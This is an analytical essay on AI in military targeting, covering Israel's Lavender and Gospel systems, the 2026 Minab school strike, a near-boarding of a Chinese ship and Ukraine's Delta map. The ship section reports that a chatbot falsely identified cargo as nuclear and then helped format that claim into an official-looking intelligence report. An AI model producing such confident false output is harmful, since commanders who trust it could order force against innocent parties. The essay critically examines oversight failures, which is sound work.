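Lowering the threshold adds names that are, on average, more likely to be wrong than those already on the list. Suppose a strict setting in the invented population finds 70 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags 0.3 per cent of everyone else. The list then has 22,410 names, of which 6 per cent are wrong. If commanders lower the threshold to the setting in the table's middle row, which finds 90 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else, they add 6,000 fighters and 3,290 non-fighters.

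The error rate of the whole list rises only from 6 to 15 per cent, but 35 per cent of the added names are wrong. A sample taken at the strict setting would contain none of the added names. If the Israeli check used a higher threshold than the attacks, the 10 per cent figure understated the risk to the people added when the threshold was lowered. To keep the error rate steady, a commander would have had to order a new sample after each change, and Abraham's sources mention no repeat of the check.

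Some people may also have objected to a higher threshold because it would leave alive more fighters who could kill Israeli soldiers once ground troops entered Gaza. But B. doubted the military value of the names that a looser definition added. They included police officers and civil defence workers, who he thought helped the Hamas government but did not really endanger soldiers.

### Why membership is a hard label

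If a model flags a yard full of lorries, another photograph may confirm that they are there, but no photograph can show whether someone belongs to an armed group. The IDF treats as lawful targets both members of an organised armed group and people who take a direct part in hostilities. Hamas also ran a government, so many people worked for Hamas-run bodies without fighting. One of Abraham's sources asked whether an unpaid helper or a man who had left the group counted as an operative.

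A model learns to answer such questions from examples that people have labelled. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. He was also troubled that the team had used "Hamas operative" loosely enough to include civil defence workers. Their calls and contacts resemble those of other civilians, so a model trained on their data will give more civilians high scores.

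A loose label can also distort the accuracy check. According to Abraham, the staff who reviewed the sample measured how well Lavender identified "affiliation with Hamas". A civil defence worker whose employer is run by Hamas might fit that description without belonging to the military wing. If the staff counted such people as correct identifications, fewer than 90 per cent of the people in the sample were lawful targets.

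The model also needs examples of people who are not militants. After the 2021 Gaza war, the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a Washington group that Israeli intelligence had briefed, reported that Israeli analysts had kept intelligence on targets but discarded material they had examined and judged not to show a target. The discarded material would have been especially useful for training because it had looked suspicious enough to examine. An official of the institute hoped that the military had since corrected the problem.

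The war may have made the scores less reliable. On 13 October 2023, Israel ordered more than one million people to leave northern Gaza (Human Rights Watch, 2024). In peacetime, frequent changes of address and phone could help to distinguish a militant, but they became ordinary for families who had fled. A model trained before the war would give many of these civilians higher scores.

### Errors after the name is on the list

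A bomb could miss the intended person even when the army had the right name. The army also had to link the man to a phone, link the phone to a house, and know that he was inside at the moment of attack. Abraham reports that on several occasions the target was not in the house when the bomb hit, because officers had not verified in real time that he was there.

These errors compound. Suppose, as an invented example, that a listed man is a fighter in 90 per cent of cases, the tracked phone is still his in 95 per cent, and he is still at home when the bomb lands in 90 per cent. If these conditions are independent, all three are true in only 77 per cent of attacks. The list's error rate alone would leave out more than half of the failures.

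The software also estimated how many other people were in a building. A soldier told The Washington Post that his unit had to use a simple formula for a bombing campaign against about 50 buildings. Analysts estimated how many people were in a district by counting phones connected to a nearby tower, then divided that figure by the number who normally lived there. If the result for a building was 25 per cent or less, the system showed a green light, and the building could go to a commander for a decision.

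If the tower detects 900 phones in a district with 4,000 residents, the estimate is 22.5 per cent and the light is green. But if only half of the people still there have a working phone, 1,800 remain, which is 45 per cent. Children often have no phone, and adults had trouble charging theirs. A district average can also hide one building where every family has stayed. The soldier said that staff might once have phoned residents to see whether they were at home, which would have been slower but more accurate.

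Identifying a building as a military target can be as uncertain as identifying a person. Of the 2,687 targets Israel reported bombing in the first five days of the war, 1,329 were "power targets", a category that includes residential towers, banks and government offices. One source told +972 Magazine that in earlier operations staff had looked for high-rises where they could attribute half a floor to Hamas. Even if software or an analyst identifies that half-floor correctly, this does not establish that destroying the whole tower is lawful. The air force's chief of staff said all the attacks had a legitimate military target.

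Amnesty International investigated two early attacks that illustrate different errors. On 10 October a strike on an apartment building in Gaza City's Sheikh Radwan neighbourhood killed 40 people, most of them women and children. A Hamas member lived upstairs but was out. A day earlier Israel had struck a market area in Jabaliya. The military said it had aimed at a mosque with Hamas operatives inside, but Amnesty found no mosque nearby in satellite images. Nobody has established whether either target came from the Gospel, so the attacks do not show how accurate it is.

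Later disclosures suggest that software also filters what analysts see. In 2026 the Israeli newspaper Haaretz published details from internal military documents about Server in the Sky, a system on board Hermes drones. It detects and classifies possible targets and determines whether to send the information to commanders or troops. Haaretz reported that Israel had used these capabilities extensively in Gaza. If the software fails to send a picture of children entering a house, an analyst may approve the attack, even after a long review, without knowing the picture exists.

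### Did the software or the rules cause the harm?

One interpretation is that the software caused the harm by naming the wrong people and leading officers to trust it. Another is that commanders chose rules that allowed many civilian deaths, and the software let the army apply those rules thousands of times. Experts in law and AI warfare who spoke to +972 Magazine stressed that the killing resulted from concerted human decisions.

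The limit on civilian deaths is the best test, because it reportedly changed while the army was using the same kinds of software. B. told Abraham that the limit fell from 15 to five after the first week, which made attacks "really difficult" because killing a whole family at home would exceed it. The army later raised it. If B. is right, the limit determined whether many of these attacks could go ahead. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the Israeli military, told The Washington Post that in 2014 the accepted ratio was one civilian for a high-level militant. The IDF says that its legal policy did not change during the war and that it does not set acceptable harm by category.

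A calculation shows why the limit on civilian deaths matters so much. Suppose the army bombs 1,000 houses, each containing one listed man and ten civilians, and one listed man in ten is a civilian too. If everyone inside dies, the attacks kill 10,100 civilians and 900 fighters. With a perfect list, the army would skip 100 houses but still kill 9,000 civilians, 11 per cent fewer, because better identification does not protect the relatives of a correctly identified man. A limit of five civilian deaths per attack would prevent all 1,000 attacks, although the 900 fighters would also survive. Real families vary in size, so the actual figures would differ.

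Other decisions raised the number of deaths per attack. Abraham's sources said the army had reserved attacks on family homes for senior commanders before 7 October, then extended them to every member of Hamas's military wing. Three of them said the army used only unguided bombs against junior men marked by Lavender, to save expensive munitions. The IDF replied that most of its munitions were precision-guided and rejected any claim of a policy to kill tens of thousands of people at home.

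According to +972 Magazine, the count of the dead after two weeks of bombing already included 1,903 children, about 1,000 women and 187 elderly men. The army gave sweeping approval to Lavender's lists at about that time, so those deaths cannot be due to that approval. However, staff had already been using Lavender as an aid, and the Gospel was also in use.

The case against the software is stronger on the number of attacks. Before the war, Israel did not routinely track junior Hamas members, and officers could build cases by hand against only a few dozen senior ones. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said analysts had once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, whereas the AI-supported target centre produced 100 a day in 2021. The table uses Israeli strike totals reported by +972 Magazine and averages calculated from them.

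| Campaign in Gaza | Targets attacked | Days | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2009 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| 2012 | about 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| 2014 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| 2023, to 10 November | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

Intelligence sources said that in 2014 and 2021 the air force ran out of targets of military value within weeks. In 2023 the target bank also ran low, but two people told The Washington Post that the Gospel refilled it quickly enough for the bombing to continue. The higher pace cannot all be due to software, because the army was also willing to attack a wider range of people and buildings than before. Without automation, though, it could hardly have compiled the tens of thousands of names and addresses it needed to carry out its decision to attack every Hamas fighter.

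Supporters argue that this speed saves lives. Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America told the newspaper that the faster Israel finds enemy capabilities, the shorter the war and the fewer the casualties. The war had lasted 14 months by then, and Gaza's health officials had counted about 45,000 Palestinian deaths, without separating civilians from fighters. Nobody has produced evidence that the war would have lasted longer without the software, though it might have. The military also said that its tools had "minimised collateral damage", but did not publish a comparison. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, judges that the evidence points to speed more than accuracy, but adds that nobody can fully verify the reports without access to the systems.

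The available evidence fits the second reading better. Commanders' rules largely determined how many civilians could die in each attack, and software greatly increased the number of attacks the army could prepare. But the software may also have made the rules easier to follow. B. said that everyone in his unit had lost people on 7 October, and that the machine "did it coldly", which "made it easier".

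## The Minab school strike: an out-of-date target record in a fast campaign

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood next to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the military force that reports to Iran's supreme leader. It had once been inside the base, and US target records still classified it as a Guard facility, although a fixed building should be the easiest kind of target to check because analysts can study it for years.

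Most of what outsiders know about the error comes from officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry, who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg. The Los Angeles Times published Bloomberg's report as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The officials described a series of preventable failures and said that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, and President Trump at first blamed Iran.

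### How many people died

Minab's prosecutor gave the most detailed count in early April. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) lists the 156 dead as 120 pupils (73 boys and 47 girls), 26 teachers, one teacher's unborn child, seven parents, a school bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic.

Most other figures are higher. In the first week, Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva said that 150 students had died, according to Stewart and Ali's *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*. Military Times reported at least 168 deaths, citing UN and Iranian officials, and Reuters' *UN rights chief urges US to conclude probe* (2026) gave Tehran's figure of more than 175 children and teachers. Bloomberg later counted more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children, three more than the prosecutor counted.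 The extra three may be the children whose remains searchers never found. Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, has spoken of 168 murdered children. *Pezeshkian Vows Iran Will Never Forget Minab School Attack*, from the partisan outlet Al-Ahed News, quotes him but also cites Iranian reports of at least 155 dead, 120 of them children.

In Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026), the Iranian-American journalist Banafsheh Zand objected that every figure came from the Iranian government and asked what 65 boys would have been doing in a girls' school. The school taught boys and girls on separate floors, which explains the boys' presence but does not resolve her objection about the sources. A UN fact-finding mission later attributed at least 178 civilian deaths to two US strikes that day, 22 of them at a sports complex in Lamerd, according to Gulf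 News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. That leaves 156 for Minab, the same as the prosecutor's total, though the mission may have relied on his count.

### What anyone could have seen

Satellite images show a wall going up between the school and the base. Amnesty International dated its construction to between 2013 and 2016, and Bloomberg's analysis found the walls and separate entrances apparently complete by 2017. All the sources put the separation at least eight years before the strike. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

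The school was easy to identify from public sources. It had a website with information about its students and teachers, and online maps labelled it as a school, according to The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* (2026), a digest of early press reports. Reuters also found it in Iranian business listings.

Zand said the school served the children of Guard navy personnel, and argued that this showed how Iran used civilians as shields. Pupils are civilians whoever their parents are, and a school keeps its protection unless someone uses it for military purposes. The UN mission found no evidence of such use here. If Iran had deliberately placed children beside the base to shield it, that would have broken the law, but the attacker would still have had to verify the target.

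### How the record survived

Former military leaders described the usual targeting process to the news site Semafor for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). They said the Minab compound would have been a deliberate target, probably on a list that the United States has compiled over decades. Central Command maintains the list and military lawyers scrutinise it. In the 24 to 48 hours before an attack, reviewers recheck that each target is legitimate. If they notice something odd, they normally ask for a further review, in which computer-vision software compares satellite images from different dates.

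The image comparison begins only after a reviewer notices an anomaly, but a reviewer without an older image may see nothing unusual. If the record describes a walled yard beside a naval base as part of the base, that description looks plausible.

Early findings traced the error to outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's own intelligence service. In March investigators did not yet fully understand how the data had reached Central Command, or why nobody had caught the problem in repeated checks. Bloomberg later partly explained this, reporting that an analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but had recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database used for targeting. The target record stayed the same for more than six years after that.

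Reviewers may have had a more direct warning. CNN reported in July 2026 that military intelligence systems had flagged the information about this target as out of date, and that users ignored the warning. If so, inattention contributed to the failure along with missing data.

A school belongs on the no-strike list. Military experts told Albergotti that if anyone had identified the site as a school, it would have come off the target list. No public account establishes whether the no-strike list included the school. If it did, somebody overlooked or overrode the entry. If it did not, a search of the list would have found no conflict, which staff could easily have taken as clearance. The list can correct a mistaken target record only if the people who maintain it use sources other than the target database, such as online maps.

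The list should also have mattered if planners wanted to hit only the base, because the school was less than 100 yards away and a sound estimate of civilian harm for the neighbouring buildings would have included it. The table shows the main chances to catch the error.

| Chance to catch the error | What could have exposed it | What sources report |
|---|---|---|
| Routine satellite analysis | New walls, entrances and play markings | An analyst noted changes by 2019, in an unconnected system |
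| No-strike list | An entry for the school | Unknown whether there was one |
| Selection for the first day | A question about the age of the record | Staff did in minutes much of the work that once took hours |
| Re-check 24 to 48 hours before | A recent image beside an old one | Unknown whether anyone compared them |
| Civilian-harm review | A map of civilian sites nearby | No specialist reviewed the site |

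After that, nobody was likely to notice the playground. A cruise missile has no crew to compare the building with its description, so final confirmation has to come from other surveillance.

Captions on news agency photographs describe two strikes about 40 minutes apart, which might have given someone one more chance to call off the second. But N.R. Jenzen-Jones, a munitions specialist who examined images for Reuters, thought that simultaneous or nearly simultaneous strikes had hit the school and the base, which would have left no time to do so.

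### People, software or both

Albergotti's sources blamed the thousands of people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs to build target lists. He argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because software can compare far more images than analysts can, and that even an internet search might have prevented the strike. Ihor Matviyuk, the Ukrainian drone maker, had no inside knowledge of the case but also thought the missiles had gone to the coordinates they were given. He thought the main problem was how close the school was to a military site.

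These explanations date from March, and Albergotti's sources were largely describing what would normally have happened. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg in September knew more about the inquiry, though they too were anonymous and could share only some of its findings. They agreed that the record was out of date but said other failures had kept anyone from noticing.

One factor was the pace of the campaign, which hit more than 1,000 targets in a day. The administration wanted an overwhelming first blow, and this left less time to finalise targets. Another was misplaced trust in Maven, which some Central Command staff expected to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence about a target. The officials could not explain why the staff expected this. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence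 its software was to blame.

People familiar with Palantir's contracts said that the government was primarily responsible for the quality of the data, but that users' understanding of such tools often differs from what the contracts specify. Staff could therefore believe that the software was checking the records while Palantir believed that the staff were. Staff apparently took the absence of an alert as reassurance, which is a different error from accepting a wrong alert. The absence of an alert is reassuring only if the software checks for the fault in question.

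Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team from ten to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the site, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had decided not to involve them in planning. Such reviews were not mandatory, but they had become routine. The officials did not know whether a review would have raised doubts about the school. It probably would have if the reviewer had mapped the civilian surroundings from outside sources, but probably not if the reviewer had relied on the target record.

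The critics explain convincingly why the last checks failed, but the error was much older than the campaign. The Pentagon made Maven central to its operations only in the year before the strike. The record had been wrong for at least eight years by then, mostly in peacetime, when there was no demand for a thousand targets a day. A longer review would have helped only if someone had used the time to look for new evidence.

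AI's direct part in the strike is much less clear. According to Bloomberg's sources, staff entered the site into Maven with its uncorrected classification, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. The sources did not establish whether an algorithm or a planner moved it up the list. Central Command had already given high priority to the Guard's navy, so either could have ranked the site highly. There is no public evidence that a detection model identified the building as military, or that Claude summarised, ranked or justified it as a target.

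After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already caught some anomalies. This supports Albergotti's view that software can help find such errors. It also suggests that the staff who expected Maven to do this in February were relying on a function it did not yet have.

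### Why another check of the same record does not help

The UN mission concluded that the missiles hit the intended building. The target record gave the correct location but the wrong description, so more accurate missiles or coordinates would not have saved anyone. A reviewer could confirm that the coordinates matched the record, that a building stood there and that the record listed it as military, and still not learn that it was a school.

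Adding more checks of the same kind gives little protection. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 wrong target descriptions enter a review. In 950 of them, someone has copied the database incorrectly, so a reviewer can find the mistake by consulting it. In the other 50, the database itself is wrong. Let S be the number of copying mistakes, D the number of database errors, c the share of copying mistakes that each check catches and n the number of checks. If each check works independently and uses only the database, then

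errors remaining = S(1 − c)ⁿ + D.

The source of the evidence matters far more than the number of checks. If each check catches 80 per cent of the copying mistakes, four checks leave about 52 errors, 50 of them in the database. A fifth check against the database reduces the total only to about 50. If the fifth reviewer instead uses a recent satellite image and catches 80 per cent of both kinds of error, only about 10 remain.

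Errors in a target database become more common as its records age. If 0.5 per cent of military sites were converted to civilian use each year, a list of 1,000 sites would contain about five civilian ones a year after a full review, and about 39 after eight years without another. The true rate is unknown, but even a low rate matters when a force plans to attack most of a long list on the same day.

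Re-checking every target need not take long. If an analyst needed half an hour to compare old and new images of a site and search for it online, checking 1,000 sites would take 500 hours. Twenty-one analysts could do that in two 12-hour days, within the normal window for the final re-check. Half an hour is a guess, and some checks would fail because clouds hid the site or it had no website. Still, the estimate suggests that the size of the first day's target list did not by itself rule out a proper re-check. Staff could also have done much of this work before the war, because the list already existed.

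Planners had reason to hurry because they wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before Tehran could respond, and each important target they left out might have made retaliation easier. But that reason applies less to one doubtful building. Central Command could have postponed that strike for a day and still attacked the other thousand targets.

### Negligence or recklessness

The UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran published its findings on 17 September 2026. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes its conclusion that there were "reasonable grounds to believe" the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Anzalone summarises this as a finding that the United States intentionally targeted a school building, which can mislead. The mission found that the building was the intended point of impact, but this does not mean those responsible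 knew it was a school.

According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission concluded that US forces had acted recklessly, "being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". Recklessness means knowing of a risk and going ahead anyway, so the finding goes beyond negligence, which is failing to notice a risk that a careful person would have seen.

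Whether the strike was reckless therefore depends largely on what the people who approved it knew. The analyst's 2019 note is weak evidence of recklessness if they could not see it. The warnings that CNN reported would be much stronger evidence if those people received them.

The mission also reported that US forces had relied, without adequate verification, on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. Bloomberg's sources did not mention a commander. Both accounts may be true, because a report of a commander would have seemed more believable if the record already described a Guard facility. But recent intelligence about a person at the site would also have been a reason to look at it again, which would make missing the school harder to excuse.

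The mission's report is not legally binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. The White House dismissed the Human Rights Council, which set up the mission, as unserious, and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. Neither response, as the press reported it, addressed the evidence about how US forces had checked the target.

### The unpublished US inquiry

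Hegseth announced a formal investigation on 13 March, led by a general from outside Central Command, and promised to share the truth "when we have it". Officials told Bloomberg in September that the inquiry had been nearly complete for several months. Its reported findings include flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on AI. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, reported that the military had also delayed a separate review of the intelligence behind the strike.

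In October, Hegseth's advisers told some Pentagon staff that the report would not be published until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest. A Pentagon official said the investigation was still going on and there were "no updates to announce at this time", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

In March, more than 120 House Democrats wrote to the Pentagon about the strike, asking whether Maven had helped to identify the school as a target and whether a person had verified the target. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand called the delay "disgraceful" in October, and Representative Thomas Massie cited the strike in a resolution to impeach Hegseth. A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the Armed Services Committee the final report within 30 days of its completion, but the Pentagon could delay that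 deadline by continuing to describe the investigation as unfinished.

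## A false chatbot report and the near-boarding of a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the same war as the Minab strike, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was circulating in the US military. Officials called off the operation shortly before it was due to begin, after discovering that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. This error was much newer than the one in the record behind the Minab strike, which had been wrong for at least eight years.

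CNN first reported the incident on 18 September 2026 in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). The article relied on unnamed sources, and more sources supported some details than others. According to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, four people told CNN that the military moved to intercept the ship, two said that armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said that aircraft were already in the air. One source called the AI-generated report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

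CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. The Pentagon and US Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to its questions. The Straits Times reported in *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) that Central Command also did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Retellings of CNN's report add no evidence because they all depend on its sources.

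The report served as a nomination, though for a boarding rather than a strike, and the identification of the cargo was a false positive. The case also shows how people can lose track of where a claim came from and how somebody reached it.

### From a manifest to a conclusion

Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, provided intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest, and an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about it. Most accounts describe the material as reporting on the manifest, so the analyst may never have seen the manifest itself. A summary can leave out whether the list was complete, who translated it, or how precisely it described each item.

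The chatbot's answer combined public information with secret signals intelligence, drawn from intercepted communications and other transmissions. Accounts differ on who combined them. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* says the chatbot did, whereas The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that the analyst fed it the mixture. An analyst who picked the documents would know what they were. If the chatbot retrieved them, the analyst might have seen only the answer unless the chatbot also listed its sources, and no account establishes whether it did.

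A shipper can falsify a manifest, and an intercepted conversation may be incomplete or misleading. Analysts therefore need to keep the sources separate, so that a reader can tell whether two of them independently support the same conclusion. CNN has not published the evidence, so the following example is invented. Suppose a manifest lists vacuum pumps, which ordinary factories and uranium enrichment plants both use, and an intercepted call links the ship to a company that once broke sanctions. Neither item shows that the cargo is nuclear, but a chatbot could still combine them into a fluent sentence about nuclear components that appears to have two sources.

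It is also unclear what kind of error the chatbot made. Several accounts call it a hallucination, the usual term for false output that a language model presents as fact. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* describes the chatbot as inventing cargo details, but most accounts say only that it misidentified the material. An invented item would have been easier to catch, because a search of the manifest would have exposed it. If the chatbot had misread a real item, the analyst might have needed an engineer to explain what the part was for.

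The analyst passed on the chatbot's answer. This may have been automation bias, depending on what else the analyst had seen. If the analyst had only the chatbot's summary, the failure was in not looking further. TechRadar says it is unclear whether the analyst knew of the mistake before the report circulated.

### How a guess came to look like an assessment

The analyst then used AI again, this time to turn the conclusion into a standard intelligence report. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* describes this as the kind of document that military decision-makers usually treat as reliable.

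US intelligence agencies adopted common standards for analysis after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons programmes. The Cipher Brief's *Sustaining Decision Advantage* explains that the methods behind these standards encourage analysts to "show their work", guard against their own biases and manage uncertainty. A reader who knows this may reasonably take a familiar layout as a sign that somebody has weighed the sources and considered other explanations. The same article warns that analysts can follow the form of the standards but neglect their purpose.

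A language model makes that easier, because it can reproduce the layout and tone of an assessment without anyone doing the work behind it. Before such tools, an analyst had to write up a guess to send it out in the standard format, and might have noticed a gap while doing so. Rewriting can also remove doubt. If the first answer said that the parts "could" have a nuclear use, a shorter version might drop the "could". Nobody has reported whether that happened here.

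The second use of AI started from the first answer, so it did not provide an independent check. It could have produced a clear, well-organised report that still contained the error about the cargo.

Errors are harder to find when a commander can't tell how each report was produced. Suppose a commander receives 100 reports in the same format. Analysts have checked the evidence for 90 of them, and those are right 95 per cent of the time. The other ten contain unchecked chatbot answers that are right 60 per cent of the time. On average, 4.5 of the checked reports and four of the unchecked ones will be wrong, so a tenth of the reports contains nearly half of the errors. If the commander could identify the unchecked reports, staff could re-examine just those ten. If all 100 look alike, staff must re-examine every one to be sure of including them, which is why some proposed remedies start with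 labelling and logging the use of AI.

### From the report to the aircraft

Commanders treated the report as accurate, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Officials apparently learned only during the late check that AI had helped to produce it. Until then, commanders could not have decided how far to trust the chatbot, because they did not know that anyone had used one. Warning them about automation bias would therefore not have helped. Senior Israeli officers had a similar problem with reports that did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source.

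By the time the aircraft took off, the claim had taken at least four forms: reporting on a manifest, a chatbot's answer, a formatted report and an operational plan. A pilot or the leader of a boarding team would normally see only the plan, or a briefing based on it. They might assume that somebody had confirmed the cargo, since forces do not usually launch aircraft on a guess. The preparations could have made the claim more believable without adding any evidence for it.

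The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* argues that a non-binding consensus on human control over nuclear weapons leaves a less visible problem, because AI elsewhere in the system may create "false confidence" in the information leaders receive. The ship incident did not involve nuclear command, but the people who ordered the interception had the same problem, since they had full authority over the decision but lacked an accurate account of the evidence.

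### Why the last check worked

Schuler (2026) writes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the operation stopped only after officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence. Rereading the chatbot report would have given them no new information about the cargo, just as rechecking the Minab target record would have given no new information about the target.

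The officials who halted the operation still had access to the original evidence, and it was good enough to expose the mistake. Somebody also had the authority to stop an operation already under way. Many reviewers in the Minab case apparently lacked these advantages.

It is unknown what prompted officials to look at the evidence. The Indian Express credits "more experienced analysts", but the other accounts do not mention them, and the detail may be the newspaper's own inference. If a rule required officials to examine the evidence before any boarding, the procedure worked, although late. But if they looked only because one person happened to feel uneasy, the next false report may get through. TechRadar found no information on which checks the report had passed before it reached the people preparing the operation.

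Because officials caught the mistake in time, The Maritime Executive considered the episode "merely a misuse of resources", though it thought a boarding would almost certainly have caused a significant diplomatic incident. That is a fair description of the damage, but it is less reassuring about other reports, because an error that nobody traces back to the evidence would not be counted as a near miss.

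People made mistakes about cargo before chatbots existed. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, of carrying chemical-weapon ingredients to Iran, but an inspection in a Saudi port found none. Comparing analysts and chatbots fairly would require the error rates of both on the same material, and no such figures are public.

### If there had been less time

Staff have a relatively good chance of catching a mistake when the target is a merchant ship. At 15 knots it covers 30 nautical miles in two hours, and an aircraft can follow it while they read the evidence. A boarding team can still discover the mistake by opening the containers, though a confrontation might start before they do. A missile strike on a lorry supposedly carrying the same parts would allow no such inspection.

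A simple model shows how the chance of stopping a mistaken operation depends on the time available. Let T be the time between the report and the operation, m the average time needed to find and read the original evidence, and q the probability that somebody tries. If that person starts at once, always recognises the error after reading the evidence, and takes a random time that follows the standard exponential distribution, then

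chance of stopping the operation = q × (1 − e^(−T/m)).

The table uses an invented average of two hours for m.

| Time before the operation | Chance of stopping it if someone tries in half of cases | Chance of stopping it if someone tries in nine cases out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 48% | 86% |
| 2 hours | 32% | 57% |
| 1 hour | 20% | 35% |
| 10 minutes | 4% | 7% |

A rule that made people look at the evidence more often would prevent many mistakes if they had six hours, but very few if they had ten minutes, unless staff could also reach the evidence faster. Extra time also has limits, as it did at Minab. If someone looks at the evidence in only half of cases, even a week of waiting cannot stop more than half of the mistaken operations.

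The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It* observes that an analyst may now get machine-generated correlations in seconds but still wait hours or days for other agencies to coordinate or for someone to validate the sources. In this case, a late source check prevented the boarding, though such waits can look like the part to cut.

### No common rule for checking

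Officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different AI tools under different safety standards, and that there is no single standard for verifying the tools' output. Schuler notes that the Pentagon's general principles require military AI to be traceable, reliable and governable, and personnel to exercise appropriate judgement. But the traceability principle does not specify which documents an analyst should reopen before sending a report, or whether the analyst should tell the reader about the chatbot.

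One of CNN's sources made the same complaint about targeting. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* quotes this person as saying there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian casualties or attacks on friendly forces. Letting each organisation choose its own methods leaves room for experiment and avoids the risk of a bad central rule affecting everyone. But it works less well once a report leaves the organisation that wrote it, because the reader does not know which checks the report was supposed to undergo.

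Intelligence agencies had discussed the danger well before the war. *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an article in the CIA's journal, acknowledged that the technology was useful for analysis but urged caution about how quickly and thoroughly agencies adopted it. Fortune's *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (2024) reported the agencies' view that users should treat it like a "crazy, drunk friend". More recently, according to The Cipher Brief, CIA deputy director Michael Ellis said analysts were still experimenting with ways to evaluate, validate and cite its results.

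One source told CNN that such hallucinations were not isolated in the intelligence community, but the accounts of CNN's story give no second case in detail and no error rate. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* reports that some officials felt AI put analysts under pressure to produce intelligence faster, and that several sources thought younger analysts trusted it too readily. Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, a Romanian account, adds that the concern about pressure came from older officials, including some who broadly support military use of AI. Their support makes the complaint harder to dismiss as hostility to new tools. The claim about younger analysts is only an impression, and inexperience could explain their trust as well as age could.

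The Pentagon's plans make a common rule more urgent. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy called for giving three million military and civilian personnel access to leading AI models at every level of classification. The Pentagon had already launched its own chatbot platform, GenAI.mil, promising that users could "conduct deep research" and "format documents", as The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* recounts. The analyst used a chatbot for much the same two tasks, but nobody has established whether it was GenAI.mil or a commercial product. A former senior official told CNN that the difference may be small, because the government's internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick".

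According to TechRadar, the Pentagon later said that more than 1.3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil and entered tens of millions of prompts within five months. That is an average of roughly 3 to 15 prompts per user per month. Unless they also used other chatbots, many users may have had little practice at noticing its mistakes. The figures cover every kind of office work and don't count wrong answers, so they cannot show how many other intelligence reports began in the same way.

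## Ukraine: who sets the order in which targets are attacked

Ukraine's forces share sightings on a digital map called Delta, where an entry can include an image, the time and the name of the crew that reported it. According to *Over 6,600 enemy targets hit daily in DELTA combat system* (2026), users add more than eight million objects to the map each month and recorded about 200,000 drone hits in June 2026, or about one for every 40 objects. Many of the objects are not targets, since Delta also shows Ukrainian units, but crews have to choose among the rest. The government influences their choice by awarding drone units points for confirmed hits, with more points for the targets it most wants destroyed.

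### From a sighting to an attack

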